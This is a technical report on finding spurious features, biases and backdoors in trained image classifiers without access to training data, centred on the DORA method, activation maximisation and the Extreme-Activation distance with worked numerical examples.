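# Finding contaminated representations in trained neural networks without a dataset

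## What counts as contamination, and what can be done without data

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic operations whose settings, the weights, are learned from examples. An image classifier takes in the pixels of a photograph and computes a score for each class. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the right class usually gets the highest score, but it does not check how the network produces that score. Networks therefore also learn things that nobody wanted, sometimes because of accidents in the training photographs and sometimes because an attacker arranged it. An inspector who has the training data can look for the cause there. Data-free inspection means looking for such faults with only the trained network.

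### Units and layers, backbone and head

The smallest part worth inspecting is a *unit*, meaning one neuron, one channel or one output of the network. A channel is a single pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image, and researchers usually average its responses into one number. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) treat each unit as a function *f* that takes the whole network's input and returns a single real number, and they call it a neural representation. A unit deep inside the network therefore includes everything upstream of it, and what it responds to is described in terms of images rather than the previous layer's outputs.

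A *layer* is a set of units side by side, *F*(*x*) = [*f*₁(*x*), …, *f*ₖ(*x*)]. In ResNet18, a small, widely used image network, the last layer before the outputs has 512 units. The output layer has 1,000, one for each class in ImageNet, a photograph collection commonly used to train and test computer vision models. Each output unit is named after its class, such as "goldfish" or "carton". Nobody assigned meanings to the other 512 units, so an inspector has to work out what they detect.

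It also helps to split a classifier into two parts, as *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does by writing the model as *M*(*x*) = *H*(*B*(*x*)). The *backbone* *B* turns the image into a list of numbers **h**, its features, and the *head* *H* turns those features into class scores. In the simplest head, the score of class *i* is *zᵢ* = **w***ᵢ*·**h** + *bᵢ*, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The split matters in practice because engineers reuse backbones that somebody else trained, attaching a new head and training only the head on their own, much smaller set of images. The new classifier can then use whatever the old backbone detects, whether or not the engineers want it to.

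### Kinds of contamination

A *contaminated unit* is one that responds to something irrelevant or harmful to the task. The best-documented case arose by accident. Many of the ImageNet training photographs labelled "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person. The watermark is a *spurious feature* because it correlates with the correct label in the training data but isn't part of what makes something a carton. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) added a transparent Chinese watermark to every image in ImageNet's validation set, which is held back for testing. ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, then classified a goldfish as a carton. Its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on real cartons rose by 40 points.

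None of the carton photographs in the original validation set has a watermark, so an ordinary test shows that ResNet-50 does unusually poorly on cartons (48% accuracy, against 76% over all classes) but not why. Researchers call reliance on a spurious feature the *Clever Hans effect*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.

Newer and larger models are less affected by this watermark, but not immune to it. Li and colleagues measured drops of 3.6 to 4.9 points in versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, and found watermarked cartons in the web-scale data behind some of them. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) examined 20 networks and added "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" to "carton" as affected classes. Watermarks remain a standard test case. *SwordBench* (2026) uses them on CLIP and two other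 image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, but it adds watermarks during training to make the models more sensitive to them, so its results don't measure how much of the original fault remains.

A *bias* is harder to locate, because the pictures may contain no stray mark. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn from images without labels. Two of them, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, learn to represent different crops of the same photograph as alike. Fish photographs often have a person in them, and a person in the centre of the frame is a reliable way to match two crops. The models came to represent fish pictures by the people in them and hardly responded to the fish. When the researchers trained fish classifiers on these representations and tested them only on photographs with people, with the classes rebalanced, accuracy fell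 from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. A network trained with labels was less affected.

Kauffmann and colleagues also class this as a Clever Hans effect, and the border between a bias and a spurious feature is not sharp. This report separates them by the source of the fault. In the carton case, the data contained a misleading mark, whereas in the fish case, the training method itself favoured one kind of content over another. A unit that detects people is useful for many other tasks, so someone inspecting the network for bizarre features could miss it.

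A *backdoor* is deliberate contamination. *FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier that reads signs correctly, except that it reports a speed limit when a stop sign carries a certain pattern. The pattern is the *trigger*, and the class that the attacker wants is the *target class*. In the classic attack, someone adds the trigger to some of the training images and relabels those images as the target class, so the network learns to associate the two. The trigger can be a small white square, a faint overlay, a photographic filter or an ordinary scene. In another of the paper's examples, a classifier recognises sheep but labels a sheep in a green meadow as a wolf. Some backdoors work on inputs of any class, while others work only on inputs from source classes that the attacker picked. Fu and colleagues consider the second kind harder to detect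 because the tie between trigger and target class is weaker.

Backdoors are designed to preserve accuracy on clean images, so a good test score is no evidence that a model is clean. Searching the training images may not reveal a backdoor either, because some attacks alter the finished network's weights directly and never add the trigger to the training data. Yu and colleagues list such attacks, including one that takes less than a tenth of a second.

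### Why the data may be missing

Sometimes the developer will not release the training data, or there is too much of it to go through. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models, the large general-purpose systems on which others build. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque topics. Part of that fall may come from the scoring, since the 2025 edition changed its indicators and made several of them harder to meet, but training data had scored badly in both earlier editions. Even companies that let anyone download their models' weights can score low, with DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26 in Stanford CRFM's summary of the index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

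Engineers download trained networks from platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub or buy them on marketplaces, but Fu and colleagues point out that the uploader often supplies no validation images. A platform that wants to screen its networks for backdoors has thousands to check, each for a different task, and no data to run through them. For some tasks, it could not even collect substitute images. Fu and colleagues give the example of a classifier for a rare disease, where the images are private and few.

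A medical example also shows what a user can miss by not knowing where the data came from. Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a model that others had trained on medical images. It scored 88.6% overall, averaged over the two classes. The test images came from two collections. On one, which contained no COVID cases, the classifier made no mistakes. On the other, it scored 75.2% and raised a false alarm on 40% of the images without COVID. PubMedCLIP was matching X-rays partly by the text annotations printed on them, and the new classifier inherited this flaw. A user who did not know which collection each image came from could not have detected the problem from the overall score.

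Using a substitute dataset when the training data is unavailable can mislead, because a dataset can only show a unit responding to what the dataset contains. Bykov and colleagues show that unit 744 in the last convolutional layer of a CLIP network responds to *Star Wars* imagery. OpenAI never published CLIP's training set, so a researcher might instead look for the ImageNet photographs that excite the unit most. ImageNet has no *Star Wars* images, so those photographs would naturally lead the researcher to the wrong conclusion about the unit. The carton watermark is a milder case of the same problem, in which even the official test set lacked what the network had learned.

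### What the inspector still has

The inspector has the weights and the architecture (the order of the network's operations) and can run the network on any input. This makes it possible to read every unit's response, feed numbers straight into the head without going through the backbone, and compute gradients, which give the direction in which to change each pixel so that a chosen unit responds more strongly. Changing the pixels this way many times produces an artificial image made to excite the unit, a procedure called *activation maximisation*. Data-free inspection requires the model file, because a commercial service that accepts pictures and returns labels permits almost none of this.

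Authors use "data-free" loosely, so the term needs a definition. Yu and colleagues use it to mean that the inspector has neither the model's training or test samples nor any samples that resemble them. Noise and optimised images do not count as data, because the inspector can make them using only the network. Many methods need more than the network, and the extra requirement often determines whether anyone can use them.

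| Needed besides the network | Example | What the extra is for |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | DORA in its synthetic mode; FreeEagle, from Fu and colleagues; HTell, from Yu and colleagues | The inspector makes every input: optimised images, optimised features or random numbers |
| Reference models | MNTD, a backdoor detector | A second classifier learns from a collection of clean and backdoored networks how the two differ |
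| The names of the classes | A comparison of output units with a dictionary of word meanings | Two outputs that respond alike although their names have little in common deserve a look |
| A few clean samples | Neural Cleanse and ABS, both backdoor detectors | Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that acts as a trigger on clean images; ABS looks for neurons that behave abnormally on them |

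The table simplifies the grades. MNTD needs a small labelled dataset to train its reference networks, so it belongs in two rows. Some forms of activation maximisation draw their images with a separately trained generator, whose training pictures influence what the inspector sees. Bykov and colleagues avoid external models partly for transparency. Class names are easy to get but help only at the output layer, because the units inside the network have none. A method can also start in the first row and finish in the last. DORA picks out odd units without any data, but to confirm that one unit detected watermarks, its developers stamped watermarks on real photographs.

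### Three different answers

Methods also differ in what they report, and good results on one kind of output are little evidence of good results on another. DORA returns a short list of suspicious units for a person to inspect. A backdoor scanner classifies the whole model as clean or backdoored, and some scanners also name the suspected target class. Yu and colleagues pose whether a model is backdoored and which class is the target as separate questions, and a scanner can correctly detect a backdoor but name the wrong target class.

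The most useful answer depends on the user. A platform deciding whether to host a file needs a verdict on the model. An engineer about to reuse a backbone would rather know which units are suspicious, so she can leave them out when she trains the new head. But a suspicious unit is not enough to conclude that the model is compromised, because the unit may have learned something rare and legitimate, or the head may give it almost no weight. Conversely, knowing that a model is backdoored does not identify the units that carry the trigger, and even knowing the correct target class does not reveal what the trigger looks like or which inputs it works on.

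### How DORA's claims changed

DORA (Data-agnOstic Representation Analysis) brought the search for odd units into the data-free setting. Bykov and colleagues first posted it on 9 June 2022 and announced the automatic detection of "potentially infected representations". The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in July 2023 is more cautious. It presents a general way of exploring how the units in a layer relate to one another, with real or synthetic images, and keeps the name DORA for the synthetic case. Bykov and colleagues now write that odd units "often" encode undesired concepts, and that some have simply learned a unique part of the task. They also concede that the method may miss contamination that has spread through a large share of the units, since it would no longer stand out, and that a unit which detects several unrelated things remains a problem for their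 measure.

Earlier work on the Clever Hans effect needed a dataset. SpRAy, the best-known example, computes which pixels drove the prediction for each image, then clusters these explanations for a person to look through. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that an analysis with SpRAy found VGG16, another ImageNet network, using the watermarks described above to recognise cartons. Bykov and colleagues object that SpRAy takes a lot of human effort and may miss artifacts that vary in shape and position.

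The journal version still makes one large claim, that no earlier method, as far as the authors knew, could identify units that had learned unintended concepts by accident or through malice. This looks too strong for backdoors, because ABS (2019) had already located neurons involved in a backdoor, though it needed clean samples to do it. DORA is new in a narrower sense, in that it looks for suspect units of any kind without a dataset and without assuming an attack. *Explaining Representations In Deep Neural Networks* (Bykov, 2026), the doctoral thesis that grew out of this research, describes its first part as an analysis of relationships among neurons that uncovers structure and spurious correlations. Its abstract does not mention working without data.

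## Making inputs that show what a unit responds to

Activation maximisation, which creates images that activate a chosen unit, dates from 2009, and much of the work since then has tried to make those images easier for people to interpret. DORA also uses the images to compute the distance between two units, based on how each unit responds to the other's images.

### Climbing towards a strong response

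The inspector starts by choosing a layer. Bykov and colleagues mostly choose the end of the backbone, which holds the most abstract detectors. Each unit then has to give one number per image, but a channel gives many. In MobileNetV2, a compact image network, the layer they inspected has 1,280 channels, and each returns a 7 × 7 grid of responses called an activation map. They average the 49 values:

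*f*(*x*) = (1/49) Σ *Aᵤᵥ*(*x*)

Here *Aᵤᵥ*(*x*) is the channel's response at row *u* and column *v* of the grid. Averaging the responses favours images that repeat a pattern everywhere, while taking the maximum lets one small patch determine the score. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) combine the two, weighting the maximum by 0.3 and the average (with negative values set to zero) by 0.7. They report steadier results than with the maximum alone, and less repetitive texture.

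Output units have no map, but the inspector must still choose whether to maximise the class score or the probability that the network computes from it. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports better images from maximising the score, possibly because an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' scores.

With a number for each unit, the task is to find

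*s̃ᵢ* = arg max *fᵢ*(*s*), over all *s* in Θ

which is the image *s* that makes unit *i* respond most strongly, out of the set Θ of images that the search allows. The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. The search begins with random noise. At each step, the computer runs the image through the network, works out the gradient of the unit's response with respect to the image, and moves the image a little in that direction:

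*x* ← *x* + *η* ∂*fᵢ*/∂*x*

The inspector has to choose the step size *η* and, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out, a stopping rule, usually a maximum number of steps, *m*. The result isn't guaranteed to be the best possible image, because there are many local peaks and a different noise start can lead to a different one. Bykov and colleagues therefore make *n* images for each unit.

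Optimised images can produce much stronger responses than any photograph. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which applies the technique to a model that predicts brain activity, the predicted response of a face-selective area was about four times as high for an optimised image as for a portrait photograph. Researchers disagree about whether such extreme images show how a unit responds to ordinary ones.

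### Why plain pixels give noise

The simplest version adjusts each pixel directly. It works badly because it produces an image full of fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) explains that extreme pixel values and regular high-frequency patterns (ones that change sharply from one pixel to the next) can produce high responses, and that nothing in the procedure keeps the image close to a real photograph.

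Olah and colleagues trace part of the noise to the network's architecture. Many networks shrink the image as they process it, by skipping positions or merging neighbouring ones, and the gradient picks up a checkerboard pattern on its way back through these layers. They admit they don't fully understand the noise, and careful tuning of the step size does not remove it. It seems closely related to adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer.

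One remedy is to penalise high frequencies. The search then maximises *f*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*), where *R* might be the total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real edges, which makes watermarks harder to find because printed characters consist largely of thin strokes. A filter that smooths flat areas but spares edges helps a little.

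Another remedy is to shift, rotate and resize the image by small random amounts before each step. The search then maximises the average response over these transformations, E[*f*(*τ*(*x*))], where *τ* is a random transformation. Noise that excites the unit only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid stops doing so when the image moves by a few pixels, but an eye or a letter still excites the unit.

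The Fourier parametrisation changes what the optimiser adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry large shapes to very fine ones that carry grain. Instead of pixels, the optimiser adjusts the coefficients *z* of these waves, and the image is

*x* = F⁻¹(*w* ⊙ *z*)

where F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels and *w* is a fixed list of multipliers that strengthens the broad waves. A step of a given size now changes large shapes more easily than grain. Fine patterns can still form if the gradient keeps pushing for them, so this is not a ban on detail. In Olah and colleagues' account, the peaks stay where they were but the slopes between them change, and the search may therefore end on a different peak. They could not tell whether the method also favours better peaks or only gets to the same ones sooner.

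Their full recipe uses 2,560 steps per image. At each step it shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. It also uses the correlations between colours in the training data, so that the optimiser can adjust colours independently. Strictly speaking, then, the original recipe was not data-free, but those few numbers contain nothing about objects or watermarks, and correlations from any large set of photographs would probably work.

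Bykov and colleagues use this method for DORA, partly because people can often interpret its images.

### Steps, images and cost

To choose *n* and *m*, Bykov and colleagues tried different values on the 1,000 output units of ResNet18. For each setting, they checked how closely the distances between units matched the distances in meaning between the class names. Making more images per unit helped slightly, and taking more steps helped far more, probably because longer runs reach better peaks. More steps also made the images visibly clearer. The test is only indirect evidence about the best settings for finding contamination, because it used named output units and measured agreement with a dictionary, while the later searches covered unnamed units inside the network.

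Those searches used 3 to 5 images per unit and 150 to 512 steps per image. The total number of gradient steps is the number of units times the images per unit times the steps per image.

| Network and layer | Units | Images per unit | Steps per image | Optimisations | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, average pooling | 512 | 5 | 500 | 2,560 | 1,280,000 |
| MobileNetV2, features | 1,280 | 5 | 500 | 6,400 | 3,200,000 |
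| DenseNet121, last feature layer | 1,024 | 5 | 150 | 5,120 | 768,000 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, layer 4 | 2,048 | 3 | 512 | 6,144 | 3,145,728 |

The 512-unit layer of ResNet18 takes 2,560 separate optimisations and 1.28 million gradient steps, each of which runs the network once forwards and once backwards. With the 2,560 steps per image of the 2017 recipe, the same layer would take about 6.6 million steps. The images do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can work on many at once, which takes less time than these counts suggest. Bykov and colleagues ran their experiments on Google Colab Pro, a rented notebook service. They cut DenseNet121 to 150 steps to save time, which is an odd choice given their own finding about steps.

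A few images may be enough to compute distances but too few for a person to name what the unit detects. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose single synthetic image suggested the tops of dogs' heads. When they made several images together and added a reward for differences between them, some had no eyes, and fur texture was the better reading. The photographs that activated the unit supported this reading, and one showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Starting from fresh noise, as DORA does, gives some variety but does not force the images to differ. The reward for differences, however, can add unrelated details to the images.

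### Newer methods and the data they bring back

The 2017 recipe often fails on newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that images made for every class of a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. Random transformations did not solve this, however many were used.

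Their own method, MACO, separates each wave's magnitude (how strong it is) from its phase (where its crests fall). People recognise objects mainly by phase, so MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over a set of natural images and adjusts only the phases. This halves the number of variables, and MACO uses only two random transformations, cropping and added noise. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses it to visualise the units behind a prediction. Computing the average requires natural images, but someone can do it once and share the result. MACO also assumes that whatever activates the unit has roughly the same mix of coarse and fine detail as an average photograph, which might not be true of a backdoor trigger made of fine noise.

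In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) fed such images back to ResNet-50 to test how well they represent their classes. The network assigned only 21% of the Fourier images and 29% of the MACO images to the intended class. On DenseNet121, one of the networks that Bykov and colleagues searched, the figures were 16% and 9%. An image can therefore strongly excite the unit it was made for and excite another unit even more. These results are for output units, and the inner units that DORA compares might behave differently.

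VITAL adjusts an image until the responses in several layers have the same distribution as those for a set of real reference images, rather than maximising a unit's response. This discourages repeated patterns. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class. CLIP, used as an independent check, recognised 67% of them, compared with 13% of MACO's images and 69% of real photographs. However, VITAL needs photographs of the class or, for an inner unit, image patches that already activate it, and an inspector who had those would have less need for a synthetic image.

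In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) use an image generator and search for words instead of pixels. A language model fills the gaps in a prompt, Stable Diffusion generates an image from it, and the unit's response to the image guides the choice of better words. The researchers call this fully data-free because it needs none of the classifier's training data. But Stable Diffusion and the two language components that handle the prompt were trained on huge collections of images and text, so DEXTER still relies on other datasets.

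The search seems useful for spurious features. Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 30 ImageNet classes and counted how many activated the intended class. For the 15 classes with spurious features, an average of 63 images did so with the search, compared with 43 when the prompt was just the class name. For the 15 classes with genuine features, the averages were 88 and 86. The search takes about ten minutes per class.

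Words work less well for units inside the network, whose patterns may have no name. Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on an inner feature of DINOv3, a recent image model, and it reached a response of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. Their own method, EnergyDPS, also uses a generator but has no prompt. It samples images from

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(*βs*(*x*))

where *p*(*x*) is the generator's estimate of how likely an image is, *s*(*x*) is the response, and *β* sets how strongly the response counts. With *β* at zero, the generator draws ordinary pictures, and raising *β* favours pictures that excite the feature. In a blind comparison on 100 features, four people gave its images an average of about 2.9 out of 4 for how clearly they showed a shared concept, against about 2 for MACO. The raters differed a great deal, though, and one of them scored the two methods almost equally.

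The generator behind EnergyDPS was trained on ImageNet. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with one trained only on faces, image quality fell noticeably. They acknowledge that a preference for natural images may hide evidence that matters to the model but does not look natural. This is a serious weakness for an inspector, because stamped characters and planted triggers often matter to the model without looking natural. The features also depended on ImageNet, because they came from a second network that Zhou and colleagues trained on a million of its images to separate mixed responses. Better image generation alone does not make a neuron easy to interpret. When they used EnergyDPS on ordinary neurons, an AI rater found a reasonably clear concept in 28% of cases, compared with 74% for the separated features.

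*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) uses the technique to visualise features inside Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The method takes only 100 steps and about a minute per feature, but its first stage uses a dataset to find when each feature is active.

The newer methods are also slow for a whole layer. On a single H100, a high-end graphics processor, Zhou and colleagues measured 48 seconds per image for MACO, 96 for EnergyDPS and 217 for DiffExplainer, a forerunner of DEXTER. At those rates, making 2,560 images one after another would take about 34 hours with MACO, 68 hours with EnergyDPS and more than six days with DiffExplainer. A small network such as ResNet18 would need less time than DINOv3. Searching existing photographs is much faster when the right ones are available. Searching all of ImageNet took 4,252 seconds, or 71 minutes, and a single pass can record the responses of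 every unit in a layer.

### The *Star Wars* unit

ImageNet lacks photographs that show what CLIP's unit 744 responds to. Bykov and colleagues compared the ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most with a synthetic image, taking both from OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of such images. Only the synthetic image contains recognisable *Star Wars* motifs.

A synthetic image is open to interpretation, and nobody outside OpenAI can check it against CLIP's training data. Bykov and colleagues therefore also cite a technique that searches for text that excites the unit. This search also pointed to *Star Wars*, which makes it less likely that they read too much into the image.

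The newer methods might do worse here, although none of their developers report trying this unit. With ImageNet as its reference set, VITAL would copy features from the misleading photographs. EnergyDPS would depend on a generator also trained on ImageNet. Stable Diffusion has a much broader range and might well draw the films, but it would be hard to tell which details came from the unit and which from the generator.

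Unit 744 is one striking example, and its image is easy to recognise because almost everyone knows the films. If a unit had learned the logo of an obscure carton factory, its image could be just as accurate, but the inspector might not recognise the logo.

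## Measuring how alike two units are

Once an inspector has synthetic images for every unit in a layer, she can run one unit's images through the network and see how strongly the other units respond. Two units that respond strongly to each other's images probably detect similar things. Bykov and colleagues express this as a single number, the *Extreme-Activation distance*, which is small for units that respond alike and larger for units that respond weakly to each other's images. The inspector can compute these distances without knowing what any unit detects, then use them to look for units that differ from the rest.

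### Why the dataset matters

The usual way to compare two units is to run a dataset through the network and correlate their responses, so the result depends on what the dataset contains. On ImageNet's validation set, ResNet18's outputs for "tennis ball" and "toy terrier" have a Pearson correlation of 0.51, where 1 means a perfect increasing linear relation and 0 means none. Bykov and colleagues could not tell whether ResNet18 links terriers with tennis balls in general or whether the correlation comes from the validation photographs.

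The Extreme-Activation distance uses only the images that excite a unit most. It comes in a natural version, based on photographs, and a synthetic version, based on images from activation maximisation. For the natural version, Bykov and colleagues split a dataset into *n* blocks of equal size and take from each block the photograph that excites the unit most. Larger blocks give more extreme photographs, because the top photograph out of 500 usually excites the unit more than the top one out of 50. The synthetic version doesn't need this selection because the optimiser has already made *n* images for each unit.

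### From responses to an angle

Let *s̃ᵢₜ* be the *t*-th synthetic image for unit *i*, and let *fⱼ* be the response of unit *j*. The average response of unit *j* to unit *i*'s images is

*μᵢⱼ* = (1/*n*) Σₜ *fⱼ*(*s̃ᵢₜ*)

The first subscript identifies the unit whose images go into the network, and the second identifies the unit that responds.

To compare units *i* and *j*, the inspector collects four of these averages into two *activation vectors*:

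**r***ᵢⱼ* = (*μᵢᵢ*, *μᵢⱼ*) and **r***ⱼᵢ* = (*μⱼᵢ*, *μⱼⱼ*)

The vector **r***ᵢⱼ* holds the responses of both units to *i*'s images, and **r***ⱼᵢ* holds their responses to *j*'s images, with unit *i*'s response first in each. On a graph with *i*'s response on one axis and *j*'s on the other, each vector is an arrow from the origin. If the units detect the same thing, the arrows point the same way. If each unit responds only to its own images, the arrows lie along different axes, so they meet at a right angle.

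The pairwise Extreme-Activation distance depends only on the angle *θ* between the arrows:

*d* = √(1 − cos *θ*) / √2, where cos *θ* = (**r***ᵢⱼ* · **r***ⱼᵢ*) / (|**r***ᵢⱼ*| |**r***ⱼᵢ*|)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the bars mean an arrow's length. Since 1 − cos *θ* equals 2 sin²(*θ*/2), the formula simplifies to *d* = sin(*θ*/2). This is half the straight-line distance between the arrows' tips after scaling both arrows to length 1. Dividing by √2 keeps *d* between 0 and 1.

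A distance of 0 means the arrows point the same way, and arrows at a right angle have a distance of about 0.71. Larger distances require negative responses, for example when each unit's images push the other unit's response below zero. In ResNet18's layer of 512 units, the network has replaced negative values with zero, so no distance there can exceed 0.71.

Bykov and colleagues illustrate the measure with photographs and five of ResNet18's output units. They divided the whole validation set into 100 blocks of 500 photographs and, for each unit, took the photograph from each block that activated it most. The arrows for "Siberian husky" and "Alaskan malamute", two similar breeds of dog, were almost parallel. Those for "Siberian husky" and "aircraft carrier" were at right angles, and the angles between "Siberian husky" and both "Samoyed" and "tiger cat" were in between. Bykov and colleagues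 chose these classes by hand to show decreasing resemblance to a husky, so the example does not test the measure.

### Using the whole layer

The pairwise form ignores every other unit in the layer. The layer-wise form describes unit *i* by how all *k* units respond to its images:

**r***ᵢ* = (*μᵢ₁*, *μᵢ₂*, …, *μᵢₖ*)

The distance formula stays the same, with *θ* now the angle between **r***ᵢ* and **r***ⱼ*. Two units are close if their images produce a similar pattern of responses across the layer. For the 512 units of ResNet18, the inspector runs all the synthetic images through the network once to fill a 512 × 512 table of averages. She can then compute all 130,816 distances in either form from this table.

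The pairwise and layer-wise forms can disagree about a unit that detects several unrelated things. Suppose unit P detects cats, R detects cars, and Q detects both. P and Q both respond with 10 to their own and each other's images, as do Q and R, but P and R don't respond to each other's images. In the pairwise form, Q is at distance 0 from both P and R, yet P and R are 0.71 apart. No map could show these distances, because if P and R were both in the same place as Q, they would be in the same place as each other. The layer-wise distances are consistent, with Q 0.30 from both P and R, and P and R 0.50 apart. But they still place Q halfway between cats and cars, although it may not detect anything between the two.

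### A worked example

Suppose that a layer has three units, A, B and C, with these average responses:

| Images made for | Response of A | Response of B | Response of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 12 |

A and B respond to each other's images almost as strongly as to their own, while C mostly responds to its own. For A and B, the pairwise vectors are (10, 8) and (7, 9):

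cos *θ* = (10 × 7 + 8 × 9) / (√164 × √130) ≈ 142 / 146.0 ≈ 0.973

*d* ≈ √(0.0275 / 2) ≈ 0.12

The angle is about 13 degrees. For A and C, the vectors are (10, 1) and (0.5, 12):

cos *θ* = (10 × 0.5 + 1 × 12) / (√101 × √144.25) ≈ 17 / 120.7 ≈ 0.141

*d* ≈ √(0.859 / 2) ≈ 0.66

This angle is about 82 degrees, nearly a right angle. The layer-wise form compares whole rows of the table and gives almost the same distances, 0.12 between A and B and 0.65 between A and C.

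### What a constant offset does

If we add 20 to every response in the table, each unit still responds more strongly to the same images by the same margin. But the vectors for A and C become (30, 21) and (20.5, 32), which are only about 22 degrees apart, and their distance falls from 0.66 to 0.19. This happens because the constant moves both vectors towards the diagonal, so they point in more similar directions.

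Adding 20 to everything keeps A closer to B than to C. An offset in one unit can reverse that order. Suppose that only C has an offset, of 50, so that it responds with 51, 51 and 62 instead of 1, 1 and 12:

| Pair | Pairwise, original | Pairwise, 20 added to all | Pairwise, 50 added to C | Layer-wise, 50 added to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| A and C | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
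| B and C | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

In the pairwise form, A now appears closer to C than to B. The layer-wise form keeps the right order but shrinks every distance, including the one between A and B, whose responses haven't changed. The distances shrink because C's large constant appears in every row and outweighs the entries in which the rows differ.

Offsets this large relative to the differences are realistic. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* studies auxiliary networks trained to split a model's activations into separate concepts. It traces a common failure of these networks, especially on vision and biology models, to a few internal dimensions that take large values on every input. At the output layer, an offset that adds the same constant to every class score leaves all the class probabilities unchanged, so two classifiers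 that always give the same answers could have quite different Extreme-Activation distances.

The natural version avoids the problem by *standardising* each unit's responses. Bykov and colleagues subtract the unit's mean response over the dataset, which removes any constant offset. They then divide by its standard deviation, the typical size of its departures from that mean, which puts all units on the same scale. Without standardisation, multiplying C's original responses by 10 would cut its pairwise distance from A from 0.66 to 0.38, although C would still detect the same thing.

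An inspector without data doesn't know how a unit responds to ordinary photographs, so she can't standardise in this way. Bykov and colleagues therefore use raw responses in the synthetic version and acknowledge that a shift changes the distances. Subtracting each unit's average response to all the synthetic images in the layer would partly fix this. It needs no data and would cancel a constant offset exactly. However, the average would describe behaviour on extreme artificial images, so the new distances might not match the natural ones any better.

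### Whether synthetic and natural angles agree

Bykov and colleagues argue that the missing standardisation does little harm in practice, because synthetic and natural images usually give similar angles. They tested this on the output layer of ResNet18, whose 1,000 units form 499,500 pairs. For each pair, they computed the natural distance from 50 photographs per class and the synthetic distance from 50 optimised images per class. They then calculated the root mean square error between the two distances over all pairs.

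Bykov and colleagues repeated this with different block sizes for the photographs and different numbers of optimisation steps. More steps brought the two distances closer together. For any number of steps, the error was lowest when the photographs came from large blocks. The synthetic distance therefore agrees best with a distance based on the photographs that excite each unit most, as it should if activation maximisation works. They also plotted the individual responses for "Samoyed" and "Siberian husky". The responses to synthetic images lay far from the range of responses to natural ones, but in roughly the same directions.

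The result supports the synthetic version at this layer, where the raw responses evidently had no offsets large enough to distort the angles. However, the test covered only this layer of one network. DORA searched for contaminated units inside networks, where offsets may be larger, and used only 3 to 5 images per unit instead of 50.

The average error over all pairs could also be small even if the two versions disagreed about the close pairs, which determine which units count as neighbours. Most pairs of ImageNet classes have little to do with each other, so both versions should put most pairs fairly far apart, and the much smaller number of close pairs would have little effect on the average. A rank correlation restricted to the close pairs would have been a harder test.

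### Comparing the distances with human meaning

Bykov and colleagues also compared the distances between output units with distances in meaning between their class names, because two versions of a measure can agree without either one capturing what the units detect. They used eight networks trained on ImageNet and eight trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of very small images in 100 classes.

Three of their four yardsticks come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific. The shortest-path distance, *l*, is the number of links between two entries. The Leacock-Chodorow distance is

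log((*l* + 1) / 2*T*) − log(1 / 2*T*)

where *T* is the depth of the hierarchy. Here *T* cancels, leaving log(*l* + 1), so this yardstick always ranks pairs in the same order as the shortest path. It only reduces the weight of differences between pairs that are already far apart.

The Wu-Palmer distance takes account of how specific the closest shared category is:

1 − 2*h* / (*hᵢ* + *hⱼ*)

where *hᵢ* and *hⱼ* are the numbers of links from the top of the hierarchy to the two entries, and *h* is the number of links to the most specific category that contains both. Two classes ten links down whose shared category is eight links down are 0.2 apart. If their shared category is only two links down, they are 0.8 apart.

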